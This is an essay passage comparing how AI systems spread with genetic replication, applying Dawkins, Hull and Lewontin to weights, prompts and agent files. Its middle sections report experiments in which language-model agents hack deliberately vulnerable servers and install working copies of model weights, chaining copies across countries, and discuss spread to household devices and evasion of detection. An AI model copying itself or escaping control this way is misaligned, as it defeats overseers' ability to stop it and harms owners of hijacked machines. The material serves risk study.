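# What is copied when AI systems spread: weights, prompts and memes compared with genes

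## What a replicator is, and which parts of an AI system can be copied

In evolutionary biology, a replicator is anything that passes on its structure through copying. Genes are the standard example. AI systems also spread by copying. A company installs one model on thousands of servers, outside developers download a model and alter it, and users carry a set of instructions from one chatbot to another. If each new system in a family were made from an older one, biologists would call the family a lineage, a chain of ancestors and descendants linked by copying. What has such a lineage passed on?

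Rabbits pass on their traits mainly through genes. An AI system has at least five parts that people or programs can copy, and these need not be copied together. For example, someone can copy an agent's instructions without the model that ran them. The copied unit is whichever part fills the gene's role. Anyone who expects natural selection to favour selfish AI systems, as the AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks does, has to identify a copied unit that carries a successful system's traits to its successors. If a safeguard controls the copying of only one part, the others may still be able to spread.

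Biologists and philosophers argued for decades over a similar question about genes and animals, and most of the vocabulary from that argument carries over to AI.

### What lasts when an organism dies

A gene is a stretch of DNA, a long molecule that stores information in the order of four chemical units. Before a cell divides, it copies its DNA so that both daughter cells receive a full set. Cells also use DNA as a template for making proteins. An organism's development depends on these proteins, as well as on food, temperature and many other factors. An organism's genotype is its inherited genetic makeup, and its phenotype is the body, chemistry and behaviour it develops.

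The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) opens with the example of a herd of deer. Some deer run faster than others, escape more predators and leave more offspring, which tend to run fast too. All of these deer die, and their DNA molecules do not last long either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), a gene loses half of its substance each time it replicates. The information in the DNA sequence lasts because cells copy it from molecule to molecule.

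In 1958 Francis Crick, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, proposed what he called the Central Dogma, which states that sequence information can pass from DNA into protein but cannot get back out of protein. AI has no such restriction. A model's output corresponds roughly to an organism's body, and developers can train one model on text that another wrote, a practice called distillation. The first model's output then helps set the second model's weights.

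### Replicators and interactors

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) as a more general term than "gene". In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), he defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". A chain letter fits this definition, and so does a meme, Dawkins's name for an idea or habit that spreads by imitation.

Because this definition is so wide, it is useful to ask how good a replicator something is. Dawkins named three properties for judging this. Longevity is how long the type survives through its copies, however briefly each copy lasts. Fecundity is how fast the copies multiply. Copying fidelity is how closely they match the original.

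Fidelity can be measured for each part or for the whole. If a copyist gets one character in 10,000 wrong, accuracy is 99.99 per cent per character, but a text of 10,000 characters will come out perfect only about 37 per cent of the time. In 1966 the biologist George Williams, whose work Dawkins extended, gave a rule for how much accuracy is enough. Under his rule, hereditary information counts as a gene, in the sense that matters for evolution, if selection for or against it is at least several times stronger than its own rate of change. Suppose readers copy a text 1 per cent more often than its rivals, but one copy in ten comes out altered. With each round of copying, the intact version keeps about 91 per cent of its previous share (1.01 times 0.90), so it becomes rarer even though it is copied more often.

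Dawkins drew two more distinctions that help describe computer files. The first is between "germ-line" and "dead-end" replicators. DNA in a hen's egg is germ-line because it could have an endless line of descendants, whereas DNA in her wing is a dead end. Similarly, the copy of a model in a server's working memory usually vanishes when the server shuts down, and new copies come from the stored file. The second distinction is between "active" replicators, which influence their own chances of being copied, and "passive" ones, which do not. A comment in a program that nobody reads and no machine executes is about as passive as a replicator can be, but it is still copied along with the code around it.

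Dawkins called an organism like the deer a vehicle, which houses replicators and works to preserve and propagate them. The philosopher David Hull thought the word too passive and too closely tied to genes in bodies, so in 1980 he proposed "interactor". *The Replicator in Retrospect* (Godfrey-Smith, 2000) sets Hull's definitions of replicator and interactor side by side. A replicator passes on its structure largely intact through successive replications. An interactor interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that makes some replicators multiply more than others. A stretch of DNA can be both, as when its own chemistry gets it copied more often than its neighbours without help from the rest of the organism's body.

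Hull's distinction between replicators and interactors cleared up a dispute over the unit of selection. Dawkins had argued that genes must be the units, because organisms are short-lived and only replicators last long enough for selection to work on them over many generations. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould replied that selection acts on whole organisms and has no access to single genes. Godfrey-Smith reads them as stressing different parts of an account of selection on which they agreed. When birds pick pale moths off dark tree trunks, the moth is the interactor and the gene for wing colour is the replicator, so asking which of them is "the" unit of selection combines two questions.

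The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates four questions that writers have often treated as one: what interacts with the environment, what replicates, who benefits in the long run, and at what level adaptations appear. The question of who benefits has caused the most trouble because it invites people to talk as if genes had plans. Godfrey-Smith seems right that there are facts about which things survived and multiplied, but no further fact about who "ultimately" gained. Similarly, the fact that a model has a million copies doesn't establish whether it wanted them.

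A replicator does not have to copy itself, although "self-replicating" is a popular and alarming word in discussions of AI. Genes don't copy themselves; proteins make new genes, using the old ones as templates. Godfrey-Smith suggests that "replicatee" would often be a better word. By his definition, the copy must resemble the original in the relevant respects, and the original's causal role in making the copy must be responsible for the resemblance. A page placed on a photocopier meets this definition, even though the machine does all the work. A father's thumb does not, even though his daughter has one too, because if he lost the tip of his, she would still be born with a whole thumb. So a file of AI weights can be a replicator even if a person types the copy command.

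### Three conditions, and what happens without each

Copying alone does not produce adaptation. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives the standard statement of the other conditions: individuals in a population must differ (variation), the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential reproduction), and parents and offspring must be correlated in these respects (inheritance).

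Lewontin reports an experiment that illustrates replication without organisms. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, in a tube with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutants, some of which replicated faster than the original. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows RNA copying. With the chemical present, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double, while the resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes.

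Now put one resistant molecule in a tube with 999 ordinary ones, add the chemical, and keep the supplies coming. After 41 minutes the ordinary molecules have doubled ten times, to about 1.02 million. The single resistant molecule has doubled twenty and a half times, to about 1.48 million. Its type has gone from 0.1 per cent of the tube to 59 per cent, and after another 41 minutes it makes up 99.95 per cent. The population has adapted to the chemical. Take away one condition at a time and see what is left:

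- **No variation.** Start with 1,000 ordinary molecules and allow no copying mistakes. After 41 minutes there are about a million of them, all just as vulnerable as the first thousand. The population has grown and has not adapted.
- **No inheritance.** Let each new molecule come out resistant with a chance of one in a thousand, whichever molecule served as its template. Resistant molecules still produce copies twice as fast, but the extra copies are no more resistant than anyone else's. The resistant share stays at about 0.1 per cent.
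- **No differential reproduction.** Leave out the chemical. Both types then double every 1.0 minutes, and the resistant share again stays at 0.1 per cent, however long the experiment runs.

In the third case the molecules are the same and only their surroundings have changed. Any advantage in copying depends on the surroundings. For example, a chatbot instruction that spreads quickly among hobbyists may have no advantage among banks.

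Lewontin pointed out that his conditions for natural selection don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so inheritance can be genetic or cultural. Godfrey-Smith goes further and argues that evolution requires heredity but not replicators. Lewontin's conditions also don't require competition for scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, selection still occurs when one divides faster than the other. AI systems could therefore undergo selection without competing for the same computer.

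Two units can also meet the conditions at once, with opposite results. In one mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus*, abnormal particles inside the cell crowd out the normal ones, so selection among particles favours the mutant. But a fungus with only mutant particles dies, so selection among whole fungi favours the normal type. Similarly, a line of text that induces AI agents to repeat it might spread from agent to agent while the operators shut down every agent they catch repeating it. In such a case, we can't say whether "the AI" is adapting until we specify which copied unit we mean.

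### The parts of an AI system

When a firm uses an AI assistant to answer its customers, the assistant's main part is a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The model's weights are the numbers that determine what it outputs. It learned them in training from texts and other material, called the training data. Ordinary code loads the weights, feeds text to the model and passes on the text it produces.

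The prompt is the text that goes into the model. It typically contains standing instructions from the firm and what the customer has just typed. The system is an agent if the code runs the model in a loop, so that the model can search a database or send an email, look at the result and decide on a next step. Many agents can run on the same model. They then differ mostly in their agent files, which are text files that hold an agent's instructions, a description of its personality, and notes it has kept from earlier work. The last part of the system is the text of the conversations themselves.

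The sizes in the table are order-of-magnitude estimates, based on two bytes per weight and about four characters per token, the word fragment developers use to measure text length.

| Part | Rough size | Who normally copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 16 gigabytes for 8 billion weights; 2 terabytes for a trillion | The developer's engineers and cloud operators; for openly released models, anyone with the disc space |
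| Code | Kilobytes for a bare program that runs a model; gigabytes with all its supporting libraries | Software engineers and automatic installers |
| Agent files and prompts | 1 to 100 kilobytes | Developers and users, and sometimes the agent |
| Training data | About 40 terabytes of plain text for 10 trillion tokens | AI companies, data suppliers and web-crawling programs |
| Conversation text | A few kilobytes to about a megabyte | The code that runs the chat, users who paste or post it, and other agents |

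For comparison, the human genome has about three billion letters. At two bits a letter, it would fit in 750 megabytes, far less than the weights of even a small language model. The sizes in the table differ by much more than that. A trillion-weight model is a hundred million times the size of a 20-kilobyte agent file, which can be sent anywhere text can.

The table leaves out personas. A persona is the character a model presents in a conversation, such as a patient tutor or a sarcastic friend. It isn't stored in a separate file. Training can put it into the weights, a developer can describe it in a prompt, and a user can bring it out over a long conversation. In biological terms it resembles a phenotype, but something is copied when people imitate a persona or ask another model to do so.

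Which of these parts is the replicator depends on where the differences lie. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes two things that people tend to use the replicator to explain. The first is how each generation gets built again, which for a complex organism involves the entire life cycle. The second is how differences pass from parent to offspring, and this is what the concept of a replicator properly explains.

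Suppose a firm runs two agents on the same model. One has an instruction file directing it to offer refunds early, and the other has a file directing it to ask questions first. The refund agent closes more cases, so the firm sets up fifty new agents with that agent's file. All fifty also need the weights, but the two original agents had identical weights, so selection could not act on them. The instruction file was the replicator under selection, and the running agent was the interactor. A year later, the firm keeps the file but replaces the model with a competitor's, which makes fewer mistakes. This time selection is between two sets of weights, because the file stays the same.

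Both parts can therefore be copied units, in the same firm and within a year of each other. The size of the copied unit depends on how often people take the system apart. Dawkins faced the same problem when deciding how finely to divide DNA. In sexual organisms, paired chromosomes swap segments, which breaks up long stretches of DNA, so only fairly short ones last for many generations. Without the swapping, he wrote, each chromosome would be a replicator, and without sex the entire genome would be one. Similarly, if a company always ships weights, code and instructions as one sealed package, the package is the unit, but if developers routinely put old instructions on new models, the parts have separate histories and need to be described separately.

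An operator can also copy everything at once by saving the complete state of a running machine and starting it up again somewhere else, much as a bacterium divides. Hull and Godfrey-Smith would count a whole bacterium as a replicator, whereas Dawkins counted only its genome, partly because he held that organisms cannot pass on changes in their structure. This objection does not apply to a saved machine, which passes on every change made to it.

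### Four questions for every candidate

Lewontin's conditions and Hull's distinction turn into four questions that one can put to any proposed copied unit in AI.

1. **How is it copied?** This covers who or what does the copying, how accurately and at what cost. A computer can check a copied file bit by bit against the original. A user who retells a clever prompt from memory has no such check.

2. **Where does variation come from?** Genes vary through copying mistakes and through the reshuffling that comes with sex. Computers make very few copying mistakes, so most variation in AI files has to come from people who edit them, from further training, or from agents that rewrite their own notes. The range of possible variants matters too. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry held that continuing, creative evolution needs replicators with an indefinitely large number of forms.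 A long text file easily has that many. A setting that is either on or off does not, even if every copy inherits it faithfully.

3. **Do descendants inherit the variation?** Variation is heritable if the descendants of different individuals show the differences too. A customer who corrects an agent in the middle of a chat has changed its behaviour for the rest of that chat. The weights are just as they were. Unless something writes the correction to a memory file, or a developer later trains on the conversation, the next chat begins without it.

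4. **Who or what selects?** Nobody picked out the resistant RNA in Spiegelman's tube once the chemical was in it; it simply doubled faster. The firm with the refund agent did pick, much as a breeder picks which dogs to mate. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, but the firm can change its mind about what it wants and start selecting for something else the next morning.

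## Copying the weights file

The most literal way to multiply an AI system is to copy its weights to another machine and run them there. Engineers do this routinely when they add servers or download an openly released model. Safety researchers worry about a rarer case, in which a model running as an agent issues the copy commands itself, without permission. The file is a replicator in both cases, but who gives the command matters a good deal for stopping the copying.

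### What a working copy needs

A weights file does nothing while it sits on a disc. To run, it needs a computer with enough fast memory to hold it and an inference server, which is a program that loads the weights and answers requests. If the copy is to act as an agent, it also needs the agent's code and a prompt. Somebody has to pay for the computer or gain access to someone else's.

A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1 trillion bytes (1 terabyte), or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second, which is ordinary for a server, can transfer the file in 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer takes a little over 22 hours. Both times assume that nothing else is using the connection.

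Running the model is harder than moving it. The inference server reads through a large part of the weights for every word fragment it produces, so the weights have to be in the memory of specialised chips called GPUs. An H100, a GPU common in data centres, has 80 gigabytes of memory. The file alone would fill twelve and a half of them, and servers usually hold eight, so the copy needs two servers, with sixteen GPUs in total. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for two H100s at 5 to 8 dollars an hour. At that price, sixteen cost roughly 960 to 1,540 dollars a day.

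Smaller models take much less time to copy and need much less hardware to run. Air and colleagues tested one with 122 billion weights that runs on two H100s. Its file is about 119 gigabytes and takes 16 minutes to send over a gigabit line. Another model, with 27 billion weights, runs on a single older GPU that rents for 1 to 2 dollars an hour.

Genes rely on outside machinery too, so these needs don't disqualify the weights as a replicator. Hintze (2026) makes the same point about whole organisms in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. Humans need a mate and amino acids their bodies can't make, and a virus uses its host's entire metabolism. Depending on servers does limit where an AI model can spread, much as depending on cells limits where a virus can.

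### Tests of agents that copy weights

Copying a file and starting a program are routine jobs for an agent with access to a command line, and some models could do them by late 2024. That December, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two openly released models had crossed a "self-replicating red line". They counted an attempt as successful if the agent produced a second, separate system that ran and worked like the first. The blogger bernardogv, in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, reports success rates of 50 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1-70B and 90 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B. In 2025 Pan's group reported 70 per cent for a model with only 32 billion weights, which had direct access to the target machine from the start.

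An agent copying itself without its owner's help would have to obtain the weights, obtain computers to run them on, install the copy and keep it running. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of these steps. In one test, the agent has to buy computing power from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks results on 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

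A model that scores 60 per cent on separate tasks may be much less likely to finish the whole job. If each of the four parts worked 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would work only 13 per cent of the time. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled to install a copy and keep it running. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions and had no evidence of a model attempting to replicate spontaneously.

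Air and colleagues, working with Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They ran an agent on one machine and gave it the address of a second, which they had built with one easily exploited security flaw and no additional defences. They prompted the agent to gain access and set up a working copy of a model there. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

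| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
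| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

The improvement within a year is large, but the 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 is its success rate at copying another model's weights, not at self-replication. Claude and GPT models run on their companies' servers, and the agents had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them Qwen's. In those runs the Qwen file was the replicator, and Claude copied it as the enzyme copied RNA in Spiegelman's tube.

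The largest Qwen model failed mostly after it had gained access. Leaving refusals aside, it took full control of the target in 64 per cent of runs but produced a working copy in only 19 per cent. AISI had found the same weakness at the installation stage. Ready-made tools may remove much of it. Clark (2026) describes another test in *Import AI 467*, in which agents with helper tools completed the copying step 88 per cent of the time. They found a vulnerability in about 80 per cent of cases and exploited it in about 53 per cent of those, so the whole sequence worked about 37 per cent of the time.

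In some runs, the agents in the Palisade test downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first machine. The files were identical, but the new one was not descended from the first machine's copy and would not have inherited any changes someone had made to the weights there. To know whether identical models form a lineage, one has to know where each file came from.

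### Whether a lineage would grow

A lineage needs copies that make further copies. Air and colleagues started the 27-billion-weight model once, on a machine in Canada, with a single prompt. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made a third in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and then the researchers stopped it. Each target machine had a suitable GPU and a deliberate flaw, and each agent had the address of the next target.

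A population of copies grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one further copy before somebody shuts it down. Epidemiologists use the same rule for infections. At a success rate of 19 per cent, each copy needs more than five attempts. The larger Qwen model's rate fell to 6 per cent at the third step of a chain, where it faced different targets, so each copy would need about seventeen. Refusals slow growth further, because a run in which the model declines the task produces no copies. At the third step, the model refused in 327 of 421 runs and produced six working copies, or one for every seventy runs.

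Seventy one-hour attempts would still take only three days, if there were seventy machines to try. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and have suitable GPUs, but they did not test this. Their targets also lacked the monitoring and other defences that real companies use. The study is good evidence that current models can carry out the sequence on easy targets, but it does not show how fast the number of copies would grow in the wild. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, called the system "more a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer, and the label seems fair.

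The shortage of GPUs would matter less if a model could run on cheap household devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) warned in October that small models may be only months from replicating on devices such as smart ovens and Android television boxes. Both work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They estimated that such replicators might double in number within days.

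In one experiment, a model with 9 billion weights got an inference server working on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, researchers ran a model with 26 billion weights on fifteen television boxes costing about 55 dollars each. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), each box held two of the model's layers, and together they produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, an agent that needs 50,000 tokens to install a copy would take about a day and a half. In a third experiment, the model GLM-5.2 spread an inference server across a network of eight simulated devices with the security removed. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

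However, GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives its size as 744 billion weights and more than a terabyte. It was too large for the devices and ran on a separate server, installing a Llama model with 8 billion weights on each device. No other openly released model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Zhou and Freeman extrapolate that small models will reach the necessary skill by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The researchers called the network test an upper bound on real-world success.

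The television boxes also make copies harder to count. None of the fifteen boxes holds a whole model, so the group is the individual that reproduces, and a second copy requires fifteen more boxes. If one box goes offline and no spare has the same layers, the whole copy stops.

Outside experts disagreed about how worried to be. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who saw "vendor exaggeration" in the post. Other sceptics said models are too big to move efficiently and could not gather enough computing power. The size objection is strong for a terabyte model but much weaker for one that fits on a single GPU. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, found it worrying that a worm could improvise ways into new devices.

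Growth also depends on how fast people remove the copies. La Nouvelle Tribune cites figures for Mirai, an earlier network of infected household devices. When internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92 per cent of the infections were gone after 14 days, against 74 per cent when nobody told the customers. At a steady pace, infections would halve every 3.8 days with quarantine and every 7.2 days without quarantine or notification. If the same rates applied to a replicator that doubled every five days, it would shrink in the first case and grow in the second. Mirai is only a rough guide, since an AI agent might respond to removal in ways that Mirai could not.

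Providers would first have to notice the copies. Hintze expects current models to be too large to spread unnoticed. Air and colleagues are less confident, because large transfers are routine in data centres and companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. They could both be right, because a 119-gigabyte transfer is ordinary between GPU servers but would be very unusual from a household device such as a smart oven.

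### Why exact copies cannot adapt

If these obstacles are overcome and a weights file does spread from machine to machine, it would be copied far more accurately than any gene. A human child has several dozen mutations that neither parent carried. When computers send a file, they check each piece for damage and resend damaged pieces. A program can also compute a short fingerprint of the whole file, which in practice changes if a single bit does. After a thousand generations of checked copying, the terabyte file would still match the original in all 8 trillion bits.

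A lineage of models that reproduces by copying its weights file lacks variation, the first of Lewontin's conditions. Hintze concludes that such a model "replicates; cannot evolve". Like RNA copied without mistakes, it can multiply without becoming any less vulnerable. A defence that stops one copy works on all the others. Some copies may survive because they never meet the defence, but their descendants are no better at resisting it. Similarly, Cavendish banana plants are clones, so a fungus that kills one plant can kill a whole plantation.

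Selection can still act if several different files are spreading at once. For example, the Qwen3.6 models with 27 and 35 billion weights succeeded in 33 and 13 per cent of attempts, respectively. If the two models start with equal numbers of copies, every copy makes one attempt per round, and none are removed, then after twenty rounds each original copy of the smaller model has about 300 descendants, counting itself, and each original copy of the larger one has about 12. The smaller model's share of all copies rises from 50 to 96 per cent.

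The population now spreads better than it did at the start, and in this sense it has adapted. But selection has only sorted files that Alibaba's engineers had already trained. Once the better file has taken over, there is nothing left to sort, and further copying will not produce a third file better than both.

A less capable model can outcompete a more capable one. The theoretical biologist alexwasburne cites the ecologist David Tilman's rule that when species share a scarce resource, the one that can reproduce on the least of it drives out the others. If memory is the scarce resource, the rule favours a file that needs little of it, provided the model can still copy the file.

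Hintze gives a reason to doubt that a lineage could evolve a less exact way of copying. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection usually favours more accurate copying, even when some variation would be useful later. Copying in organisms never becomes perfectly accurate, partly because accuracy takes resources, but for computer files the exact method is already the one that takes the fewest. A program designed to change the weights can add variation, as in some of Hintze's laboratory experiments, but a plain file copy has no such step.

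### When identical copies drift apart

In practice, copies of a model soon behave differently. Two copies started from the same file can act quite differently within a week if one books appointments for a dentist and the other debugs code. This looks like the variation that was missing, but whether selection can build on it depends on which differences would appear in a third copy made from one of the two.

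Some differences between copies are not recorded in the weights file. Inference servers usually choose each word fragment partly at random, so two identical copies can respond differently to the same prompt. One of them may happen to make a choice that helps it spread, but a new copy of its weights makes its own random choices and is no more likely than any other identical copy to make the same one.

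It is less clear whether differences in how each machine is set up are heritable. In the Palisade test, Air and colleagues found that the agents used different folders, startup scripts and configuration formats for their copies. These differences could matter if defenders search for a particular layout. They are heritable if a new copy reproduces its parent's layout when it sets up the next machine. If every agent chooses a layout from scratch, the descendants of a copy with an unusual layout are no more likely to have one than those of other copies.

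Notes and prompts can be heritable. In the chain from Canada to India, each agent passed on the original prompt together with the weights. If one agent had added a line about which kinds of machine were worth trying, the next copy would have started with that line. If the line helped, copies with it would have become more common. Selection would then have acted on the text, as it did with the refund agents, while the weights stayed identical. An agent could even pass the text to a different model without copying the weights.

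Unlike ordinary file copying, compression changes the weights slightly. An engineer or an agent can fit a model onto a smaller machine by storing each weight with fewer bits. At half a byte per weight, the 500-billion-weight model shrinks from 1 terabyte to 250 gigabytes and fits on four H100s instead of thirteen. Every later copy of the compressed file inherits the changes to the weights. Where memory is scarce, selection could favour the smaller version. But there are only a few useful levels of compression, far fewer than the indefinitely large number of forms that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry require, and each step down discards detail that can't be recovered from the compressed file.

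Further training has no such limit. Fine-tuning can change billions of weights at once, and exact copying then preserves the result for any number of generations. This is the only case in which the objection succeeds for the weights themselves. Fine-tuning requires data, a training program and usually more memory than running the model, so it would be difficult for a lineage running on borrowed television boxes. Hintze lists copying followed by fine-tuning as a possible way for a model to reproduce, but did not test it. Human developers already routinely copy and fine-tune openly released models, and they decide which results to keep.

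## Laboratory tests of which copied unit can evolve

Hintze, who studies artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, tested three other ways for a language model to reproduce, to see whether selection can build on what the offspring inherit. A parent can pass on a short text from which a new model learns its weights from scratch. It can pass on its own weights with a few random changes. Or it can pass on a text and also teach the new model some of what it has learned.

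Most of the models are tiny (10,000 to 1.2 million weights) because evolution takes many generations and each one uses computing time. The paper is a preprint with a single author. An AI coding agent, Claude Opus 5.5, helped write the code and ran the experiments, and Hintze checked its work. The results are provisional until another group repeats them.

### One description with two uses

In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann lectured on machines that reproduce, and a colleague published the lectures after von Neumann's death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. Factories usually make things simpler than themselves, but organisms have given rise to more complex organisms. According to Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann was looking for the level of complexity at which machines could also give rise to more complex machines.

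His design has a constructor, a copier and a description of the machine. The constructor reads the description and builds a new constructor and a new copier. It cannot build a new description this way, because the description would have to contain a complete description of itself as well as of the other two parts. So the copier duplicates the description character by character, without interpreting it, and the new machine receives the duplicate.

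A bakery can work in the same way. The baker follows a recipe to make bread and photocopies it for each new branch. If the baker misreads the recipe, one batch comes out wrong. If a smudge on the photocopy turns 10 grams of salt into 100, the new branch bakes salty bread, and so does every branch that copies its recipe. Descendants in von Neumann's design likewise inherit changes to the description but not damage to the finished machine. Cells also both follow and copy their DNA, although nobody knew its structure until 1953.

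Hintze's description is a short Python program, which he calls the genome. A model normally cannot read its own weights, but it can learn to write out a text. One generation goes as follows:

1. A supervising program, "the box", runs the genome, which writes a training script.
2. The script creates a model with random weights and trains it on the text of the genome until it has more or less memorised it.
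3. The box gives the new model a fixed opening phrase, "Let there be life!", and records what it writes. This text is the next genome.

The box prevents programs from copying the parent's weights file, so a child inherits only what is in the text. Mutations arise because the box samples each character from the model's probabilities, and a model that has not memorised the genome perfectly sometimes produces a wrong character. The genome is the replicator here, and the trained weights correspond to the body.

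### A genome of 1,791 bytes

The simplest genome is 1,791 bytes, about a page of text, and builds a model with 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and took 20 offspring from each parent. The number that matched their parent exactly was 14 in the first generation, 15 in the second and 14 in the third. None of the others could reproduce, because almost any change to computer code breaks it. One saved its trained model as "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model", so the box never found the file.

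A program with a lethal mutation has no offspring to inherit it, so Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments to the program, which Python ignores when it runs the code. In one descendant the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and the program still worked. All 20 of its offspring had "evs." too, as did all 20 offspring of one of those. The program therefore showed heritable variation, which exact copies of a weights file lack.

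Other language models can write such genomes. Hintze described the box to nine flagship models, and five wrote a genome whose offspring also reproduced. Two of seven openly released models with 14 to 32 billion weights succeeded, but none of the eighteen compressed models he ran locally did. People or large models still had to design the first replicator, and the experiments do not show how one might arise without a designer.

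### How many copying errors a genome can tolerate

Variation has a price, since a long genome with a high error rate soon loses its contents. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out a limit, now called the error threshold. Suppose each character goes wrong with probability *u*. A genome of *L* characters then comes out exact with probability (1 − *u*)^*L*, which is close to e^(−*uL*). Suppose also that the intact genome produces σ times as many copies as its mutants do. It holds its place in the population only if σ times the exact share is greater than 1, which gives a maximum length:

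*L*_max ≈ ln σ / *u*

Williams's rule about genes depends on a similar calculation. If copying makes one error in 100 characters and the intact genome produces ten times as many copies as its mutants, the limit on genome length is 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) divided by 0.01, or 230 characters. Halving the error rate doubles this limit, as does raising the intact genome's advantage from tenfold to a hundredfold. With an advantage of about 2.7, the limit is 100 characters. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* (Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry, 2014) gives the same figure for RNA at this error rate. In the HIV simulations in *Stochastic Simulations Suggest that HIV-1 Survives Close to Its Error Threshold*, the tolerable error rate fell almost in inverse proportion to genome length, as the formula predicts.

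Harmless mutations raise the limit. If half of all errors have no effect, it increases from 230 characters to about 460 under the version of the formula in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*. The simple formula also assumes that all mutants reproduce equally poorly. According to *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, the position of the threshold, and even its existence, depends on how well each mutant reproduces.

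Hintze's simplest genome was well within the limit. Its 43 exact copies out of 60 imply about one error in 5,400 characters, if errors are independent. With a tenfold advantage, the limit would be around 12,400 characters, seven times the genome's length. But its mutants left no offspring, so a different limit applies. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) distinguishes the error threshold, above which a population loses its best genotype, from an extinction threshold, above which lethal mutations destroy the whole population. A population avoids extinction if each parent leaves at least one working offspring on average. This genome has 20 offspring, 72 per cent of them exact copies, so it leaves about 14 that work.

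The error threshold creates a puzzle about the origin of life, which *Hypercycle* calls Eigen's paradox. Accurate copying requires complex machinery, but the instructions for that machinery make the genome longer, and a longer genome needs even more accurate copying. Hintze's genomes can be short because they don't have to encode the box, Python, or the software library that does the training.

### Selection for better copying

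To see whether selection could improve copying, Hintze built a deliberately poor replicator. Its genome has 48 comment lines containing simple arithmetic. Python skips these lines, but the training script reads them and uses the results to set the model's size, how long it trains and how much each training step changes its weights. A mutation in one of these lines shifts a setting slightly without breaking the program. The ancestor's settings were so poor that only 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies.

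A hundred organisms, each a genome with its trained model, competed for 16 generations. Each received the same amount of computation and used whatever remained after training to produce offspring. The ancestor had enough left for 24 offspring. On average 1.3 of them would be exact copies, only just enough to replace the parent, and in the next three generations no more than 12 of the 100 organisms could reproduce. By the last generation, 92 per cent of copies were exact, and the error rate had fallen from roughly one character in 950 to one in 33,000.

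Two mutations account for the improvement. Each deleted a line break between two of the comment lines, which disabled both lines. One mutation made the model slightly larger, and the other made it learn faster. All 88 organisms that could reproduce in the last generation had inherited both mutations. Nobody had chosen them, and the box does not inspect genomes. Still, this was one population, and selection was tuning an existing design in which Hintze had placed the important settings where mutations could change them safely.

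The outcome depends heavily on how success is measured. In an earlier run, Hintze gave organisms more offspring the faster they replicated, without checking that the offspring worked. One mutant's settings were so broken that it barely trained its model, so it replicated far faster than the rest. It filled 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

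Selection for speed had worked in an earlier experiment, *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021). Each program there also trained a network to write out the program's code, but it launched offspring only after the network had got the code right. A program therefore could not gain speed by skipping the copying, as Hintze's mutant did. Sixteen programs ran at a time, and new ones replaced the oldest. Over 500 programs, the average time needed to reproduce fell from 175 seconds to 41.

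### What adapts and what drifts

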